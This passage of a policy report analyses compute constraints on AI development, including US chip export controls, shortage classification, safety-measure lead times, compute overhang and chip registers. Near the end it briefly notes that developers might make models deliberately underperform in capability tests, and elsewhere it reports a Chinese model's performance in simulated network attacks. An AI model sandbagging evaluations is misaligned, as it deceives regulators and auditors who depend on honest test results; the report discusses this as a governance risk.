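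US policy was becoming stricter again by the end of the year. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had since agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, the Chip Security Act would target smuggling, and the Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The defence bill still had to pass both chambers.

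### How far the controls hold China back

About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. China therefore has about a seventh as much. If its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would need just over two years to reach the present US level:

log 7.2 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 2.2 years

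This overstates the effect of the controls, because American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway. Unfilled orders give a more direct estimate. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, each about as fast as an H100. If China had 10% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, filling those orders would have doubled its stock. But buyers may have ordered more than they expected to receive, and Beijing's restrictions would have blocked some of the purchases even without the American controls.

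The gap in capability between American and Chinese models seems smaller than the gap in chips. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. These results cover only cybersecurity, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards.

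Chinese developers have also found ways around the controls. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and placed it on a trade blacklist in November. Under the old rules, developers could also legally rent chips abroad. Both practices mean China's 10% share understates the computing power its developers can use, because a chip in a Singapore data centre does not count towards that share.

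Domestic chips are the other substitute. CEPA reports that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its top AI chips in 2026, whereas a US official had expected it to make no more than 200,000 in 2025. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman's opinion piece in Townhall, claims without citing a source that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips of all kinds in the first half of 2026.

The former congressman argues that export controls encourage such substitutes. After Congress tightened the rules on satellite exports in 1998, foreign manufacturers began building satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of US restrictions. The comparison is reasonable, but Beijing would probably have supported its own chipmakers even without the controls. Rostoum also notes that Huawei's chips are still well behind Nvidia's for frontier training. She thinks the controls work only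 if governments update them faster than companies find workarounds.

Export controls on China probably make chips easier for American developers to get. Nvidia and memory makers can sell other customers what they would have sold to China. So while factories are sold out, the controls change who gets the chips more than how many the world produces.

### A test for mixed cases

A shortage is policy-made if a public body caused it by forbidding, refusing or delaying something, and reversing that decision would give developers more of the scarce input or give it to them sooner.

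The first condition is necessary because governments could relieve almost any shortage if they tried hard enough. A state could pay for new transformer factories, for example, but not paying for them is different from forbidding them. The second condition excludes decisions that make no difference. If a site is under a one-year moratorium but will not receive its transformer for five years, lifting the moratorium would not get it power any sooner.

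A policy-made shortage counts as governance only if the public body meant to restrain AI development.

| Case | What would happen if the decision were reversed | Main motive | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas pause on grid connections | some sites would open a few months sooner | electricity bills, grid reliability, water | policy-made shortage |
| Local bans and power caps | sites with power and equipment could go ahead | bills, water, pollution, local control | policy-made shortage, mostly local |
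| Slow federal reviews | new power lines could open about two years sooner | environmental protection | partly policy-made, partly a hard limit |
| US controls on the most powerful chips | China would get more chips, mostly at other buyers' expense | national security | governance of Chinese AI |
| US conditions on H200 sales | probably little, while Beijing limits purchases | national security | probably not binding |
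| Late transformers | no public decision to reverse | none | hard limit |

The export controls are the hardest to classify by motive because officials want to limit AI development in China but speed it up at home. The controls therefore meet the condition of intent for Chinese developers, but not for the industry as a whole.

### How the answer changes

If every shortage caused by policy counted as governance, governance would have been the first constraint on Chinese developers. The export controls began in 2022, before the shortages of packaging and memory that followed the AI boom. For American developers the order would stay the same, because those shortages began well before the Texas pause.

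If shortages caused by policy were counted as physical limits, the claim that physical limits come first would be nearly impossible to disprove, because almost any law that restricts data centres or chips works by making something scarce. China's lack of chips would support the claim, and so would any future slowdown caused by moratoria, even though a legislature could end that slowdown with a single vote.

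If only measures meant to limit AI development count as governance, the Texas pause, the ballot measures and the slow permits don't count. For American developers, that leaves the safety pauses of 2026 and the order against Fable 5, none of which caused a marked slowdown. The export controls still count for Chinese developers.

It is right to require intent when asking whether society has chosen to restrain AI. Intent matters less when forecasting when growth in computing power will slow, because a data centre without a permit adds no computing power, whatever the official's reasons. Shortages caused by policy could also make electricity limit growth sooner. For example, if a quarter of the grid's 76 gigawatts of flexible capacity became unavailable, the workarounds for slow grid connections would run out about four months sooner, in the spring or early summer of 2028.

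### Will the data centres just move?

Critics of local restrictions argue that projects will move to other states, as some analysts told Reuters after the elections. The exemptions in Texas made this easy because a developer could look for land outside ERCOT's grid or generate its own power. On-site gas turbines might then add to the air pollution residents complain about.

Such rules are also poorly targeted if the goal is to make AI safer. The Texas pause applied equally to cryptocurrency mines and frontier training sites, and a 25-megawatt cap applies equally to careful and reckless developers. Restrictions may even help the companies already ahead. National Law Review reports early signs that data centres with permits and power are becoming more valuable, because new competitors will find it harder to build.

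Moving a project still takes time, because a developer that leaves Texas has to find another site and apply for a new connection. It may also forfeit part of its deposit. One town's ban barely matters while hundreds of other towns are available, but developers have fewer alternatives if several large states restrict data centres at once. They could then build abroad, where American voters have no say. The United States has considered allowing the United Arab Emirates to import at least 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to CEPA, and the negotiations covered where the chips would be and who would operate them.

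## When do safety measures need to be ready?

Safety measures have lead times too. An agency has to hire testers, and a developer has to build and test safeguards before relying on them. A shortage of money, chips or electricity might slow AI progress enough for both to finish in time, but only if the shortage comes before the capabilities they are preparing for.

The earliest plausible dates for such a slowdown are in 2027 and 2028, and the dangerous capabilities could arrive before or after them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) says governments should be slowing development aggressively by the time an "Automated Coder" arrives. This is an AI so useful that companies would sooner fire all their human software engineers than stop using it. The group's members give median arrival dates from 2027 to 2030.

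### Three cases

A measure is ready in time if work on it starts early enough:

**latest start = arrival of the dangerous capability − lead time of the measure**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety measure takes 24 months to prepare and that forecasters expect a hard limit to halve the speed of progress from month 36. On the present trend, the dangerous capability would arrive in either month 18 or month 48. In the second case, 12 months of progress remain at month 36. At half speed they take 24 months, so the capability arrives in month 60.

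| Case | Capability arrives | Latest start | Work starts today | Work starts in month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit comes first | month 60 | month 36 | ready 36 months early | ready just in time |
| The danger comes first | month 18 | six months ago | 6 months late | 42 months late |
| No limit binds this decade | month 48 | month 24 | ready 24 months early | 12 months late |

If the limit comes first, regulators can use the extra time to write rules based on evidence, and developers can test safeguards on several generations of models before they need them. Waiting does little harm at first, but a government that waits until month 36 because it expects a slowdown will be a year late if the slowdown doesn't come.

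Twenty-four months may also be optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

**If the dangerous capability arrives before the safety measure is ready**, at month 18 rather than month 24, even a government that starts today will be six months late and will need a stopgap. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a temporary pause with almost no preparation, for example by requiring developers to use all their compute to serve customers. A six-month pause would delay the capability until month 24. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, so they would probably keep their lead through a six-month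 pause. Developers need secure storage for model weights, monitoring of their own agents, and a way to withdraw a model quickly.

For cyberattacks, this case already describes 2026. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" before any hard limit had markedly slowed the growth of compute.

**No limit binds.** Only governance can then slow development, and safety research has to keep up with models that improve at full speed. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this as a race against a deadline. In his scenario, AI goes from the Automated Coder to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, and a regulator can afford another 12 months of delay before a rival catches up. To keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a set ceiling, safety research must cut the danger of the final model 57-fold, or by about 5.8 halvings. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes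 2.9 months:

5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months, out of 30

If safety research were half as productive, it would take 34 months and no plan could succeed. These numbers are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project and on Gan's assumptions. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces risk, which is a reason to start early.

A regulator does not know whether the capability will arrive in month 18 or month 48. Waiting a year adds 12 months without protection in the first case and loses nothing in the second. But the regulator may learn enough in that year to write a better rule. Waiting therefore makes sense for rules that would be hard to change later, but not for hiring and training staff.

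### What a bottleneck leaves untouched

A slowdown helps evaluators most. At the 2026 rate, the time horizon of the best models doubles during a four-month test. At half that rate, it grows by only about 40%, so the results are less out of date when lawmakers read them.

But a shortage of new chips doesn't restrict models that already exist. Training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, points out that the training chips become available to run copies once training ends. A reader of a blog post by the research group AI Impacts guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and could run on about eight. By that guess, the training cluster could run about 1,250 copies at once.

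Developers also cannot recall a model whose weights they have published. Kimi K3, which once completed a whole simulated attack on a corporate network, will stay available no matter how scarce chips become.

Better algorithms let people with fewer chips match today's capabilities. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with 10% of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% could do so in about four and a half. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, as some newer estimates allow, the first developer would need one year and the second would need two.

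Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, and they probably would under a hard limit too. A hard limit would not stop the leader, so a smaller developer might never catch up. The smaller developer could still reach the capabilities that worry regulators now, so software companies gain little by waiting to fix the flaws that current models can find.

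### Compute overhang

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would make later progress dangerously fast. Suppose a law caps the size of training runs for two years while the stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. On the day the cap ends, developers could train with 6.25 times as much compute as before. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the combined gain would be:

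2.5² × 3² ≈ 56-fold

Models could then complete tasks about six times as long (56^0.45), according to the relation Whitfill and colleagues estimated between training compute and time horizon. This stored-up potential is called a compute overhang. The progress would come in one or two training runs instead of over two years, which would leave researchers little time to study the models in between.

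AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for an overhang. The limit must end suddenly or developers must evade it, and they must then be able to catch up with where they would have been without it. The post gives reasons to doubt that they could catch up fully. A 10²⁸ FLOP training run goes better if the developer did a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. A pause also deprives developers of the revenue, investment and AI assistance that better models would have brought.

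AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technical progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963. It then rose quickly once drivers could buy jet engines developed for aircraft, but did not quite return to its old trend.

The post suggests several reasons. Governments seldom lift a ban all at once. When scientists ended their 1970s pause on recombinant DNA work, for example, strict guidelines replaced it. Investors and students may leave a field that a government has banned. Chipmakers would also have less reason to improve AI chips if their best customers could not use them for training.

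This last reply looks weaker in 2026. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* objects that demand for running existing models would keep growing during a pause, and inference already takes a large share of OpenAI's compute. A cap on training would probably slow chip production, but it would not stop it.

Fast catch-up might not raise the total risk. In one of Gan's calculations, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even though safety research achieves nothing. The developer resumes with more compute and so spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because a more dangerous model is in use during the pause. These results depend on the assumption that developing a model twice as fast does not make each step more dangerous, which people who worry about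 an overhang dispute.

Hard limits create less of an overhang than a legal cap does. If factories cannot make enough chips, or nobody will pay for them, few spare chips accumulate. AI Impacts says the overhang argument does not apply when compute just becomes more expensive. A power shortage is an exception because chips can pile up in warehouses. If a developer ran 100,000 chips and had 100,000 more in storage, a new grid connection could double its compute within weeks.

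Progress in fibre-optic cables also caught up after a technical obstacle. It stalled because the next generation needed three design changes at once, then returned to its old trend. AI Impacts sets this case aside because no outside event caused the pause. For the same reason, the case is a poor guide to bans but a somewhat better one to hard limits.

The overhang argument is a good reason to plan how a restriction will end, for example by raising a cap in steps, but a weaker reason to reject restrictions altogether. As *Against "argument from overhang risk"* notes, people use it for quite different claims, and a pause followed by some catch-up can still be worth having even if it helps less than it first appears.

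Growing stocks of chips cause another problem for agreements between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that pause development but keep adding compute, so a country that cheats can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. In his example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years later. In month 19, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 32.

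The inputs are illustrative, but the mechanism is a reason for governments to develop cheap verification before they negotiate. It also suggests that a chip shortage would make an agreement easier to keep, because neither side could add compute as quickly.

### Would scarcity make developers less careful?

Safety research uses chips that a developer could otherwise use to serve paying customers or build better models. A developer short of chips may therefore be tempted to cut this research, and one short of cash has even more reason to, because customers don't pay for it.

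Fast growth in compute makes caution cheaper. Suppose a developer uses half its compute for capability research and postpones its whole research plan by a year to work on safety. How much compute the plan then takes depends on how fast its stock has grown:

| Growth of compute during the year | Share needed for the old plan | Share freed for other work |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 2.5-fold | 20% | 30% |
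| none | 50% | none |

The first row is Gan's example, and the others apply his formula to slower growth. With no growth, the developer would have to take the chips for safety work from its customers or from its other research.

In 2026, OpenAI adopted its costly new monitoring system while chips were short, which is evidence against the fear that scarcity makes developers careless. But it did so after the Hugging Face break-in, and it might not have done the same without such an incident.

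A legal minimum for safety work would prevent developers from competing by cutting it. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers devote perhaps 25% of their compute to safety research, starting at about 5%, and publish the results. Publishing is meant to deter companies from relabelling ordinary research as safety work, since they would be paying for discoveries that their competitors could also use.

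Scarcity could also leave fewer developers to oversee. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten American firms that produce frontier systems. If a funding collapse left only the richest, such as Google and Meta, an agency could more easily place inspectors in all of them.

However, those companies would have more power over everyone else, which is Carlsmith's main worry about some forms of restraint. He sees less danger in domestic regulation, because a regulator can approve or refuse a technology without controlling it, as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them. A funding collapse might also spread development out rather than concentrate it, since bankrupt cloud companies would sell their chips cheaply.

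### Chips as a point of oversight

The inputs that are hard to get are also easier to monitor. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make compute useful to regulators. Large clusters are detectable, because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas an algorithm is easy to copy. It is also quantifiable, and a few companies control key steps of its production. These properties let governments see who is developing advanced AI and influence who can develop it.

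For example, suppose a developer declares 60,000 H100s at a site that draws 170 megawatts. That is enough power for 100,000, so an inspector would have a good reason to visit.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a system based on this. Data centre operators would report how customers use their facilities, regulators could approve large projects in advance, and an international agency would check national rules. Countries without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips. Threatening to block imports works best while chips are scarce and few companies make them, because a country that can buy elsewhere has little reason to comply.

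Chip registers are also much more useful if they start early. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total sold will rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 53 million a year later and 345 million by the end of 2028. A register of all sales from January 2027 would therefore cover about 85% of the world's AI compute two years later:

(345 − 53) ÷ 345 ≈ 85%

A register that began in January 2029 would not reach that share until the end of 2030. Regulators could find many of the older chips through the records of the five companies that own most of them, but not the chips that smugglers have already moved.

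An inspector can count the chips in a building more easily than they can tell whether the chips are training a model or answering customers. To find out, the AI Futures Project would place auditors inside the companies. For agreements between governments that don't trust each other, it recommends developing hardware such as taps on data-centre networks. Algorithmic research is even harder to monitor, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody was doing it in secret would be frightening. He expects that controlling compute could hold back the most dangerous capabilities for at least a few years, but probably not for decades.

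### Why compute thresholds are weakening

Several laws use the size of a training run to decide which models to regulate. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10²⁶. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that this approach was attractive because larger runs produced more capable models in a fairly predictable way, and only a few rich companies could afford them.

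The link between training compute and capability weakens when developers improve models after pre-training. Suppose a model takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just under the EU threshold. Its developer then lets it attempt each hard problem 1,000 times and keeps an answer that passes a check. The system can now solve problems the model usually fails, but the extra compute went into inference, so it doesn't count toward a training threshold.

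Counting training compute is less clear-cut for reinforcement learning, because a rule has to specify whether to include the compute a model uses to generate its attempts. Caputo thinks the Act's reference to "cumulative compute" used for training would have to be read quite broadly to cover the gains of reasoning models.

Algorithmic progress also weakens any fixed threshold. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take less than 10²⁵ FLOP a little over two years from now. The threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. The cluster of 100,000 H100s in the opening example passes 10²⁵ FLOP in three days.

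Caputo wrote in January 2025, when larger pre-training runs seemed to be producing disappointing returns. Training compute has kept growing since, so a high compute threshold still covers most frontier developers. Such a threshold is more useful for deciding which developers to examine than for judging how dangerous a model is. The EU can also designate a model based on its capabilities, regardless of its training compute.

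A hard limit on money or power would probably make training-compute thresholds a less reliable guide to how dangerous a model is. A developer that could not afford or power a larger training run would put more effort into algorithms, reinforcement learning and inference, and its models could become more dangerous while their training compute stayed the same.

Caputo recommends more transparency and monitoring of other inputs, including inference compute. Regulators could also set a threshold for a developer's total compute, covering both training and inference. This threshold would also cover some companies that only run other people's models, but an agency could exempt them after a brief review. The AI Futures Project would measure capabilities directly and tighten the rules as capabilities rise. It warns that developers might deliberately make their models underperform in such tests, so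 auditors would also need access to the training records.

### What to prepare now

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that most preparation can wait because a superintelligent AI that reliably does what people want could help solve the remaining problems. On this view, only learning to make such an AI is urgent. The argument might hold for problems that arise only after superintelligence, but it does not hold for cyberattacks in 2026 or for the testing needed to tell whether such an AI is reliable.

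*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating now while they build the capacity to regulate competently later. This approach suits uncertainty about the order of events, provided that the capacity is built. Too little capacity could leave models untested under the framework reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology. It would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release, but a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. If developers released 24 frontier models a year and a team needed two months to evaluate each, CAISI would need four teams to test them all. With two teams, half the models would be released untested.

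Other low-cost preparations have support from people who disagree about how strict the eventual rules should be. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for public institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and track its capabilities. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* asks companies to publish how much of their own research they have automated, which would give outsiders earlier warning that the danger may arrive before safety measures are ready.

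| Measure | When it is worth taking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and tools for testing models | all three cases | slow to build, and useful even if progress slows |
| Reports on incidents and automated research | all three cases | help to show which case holds |
| A register of new AI chips | all three cases | covers less of the stock the later it starts |
| Secure model weights and faster software repairs | all three cases | protect against models that already exist |
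| Trial runs for auditors inside companies, and legal power to order a short pause | all three cases | make a later emergency order quicker and less clumsy |
| An actual pause | the danger comes first | buys time for measures that are late |
| Detailed licensing based on proof of safety | the limit comes first; otherwise only if work starts now | takes years to design and needs skilled assessors |
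| An international agreement to slow development | mainly if no limit binds | one country can slow down alone for only about a year before a rival catches up |
| Gradual release of stored chips or raised caps | after a cap or a long power shortage | prevents a sudden jump in training compute |

Legislators could write the conditions that trigger the stricter measures into law in advance, such as a test result or a stated degree of automation in AI research. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees the Automated Coder has arrived, developers may already have passed more dangerous milestones. If people argued for a year over whether a condition had been met, they would use up half the lead time of the measure in the example.
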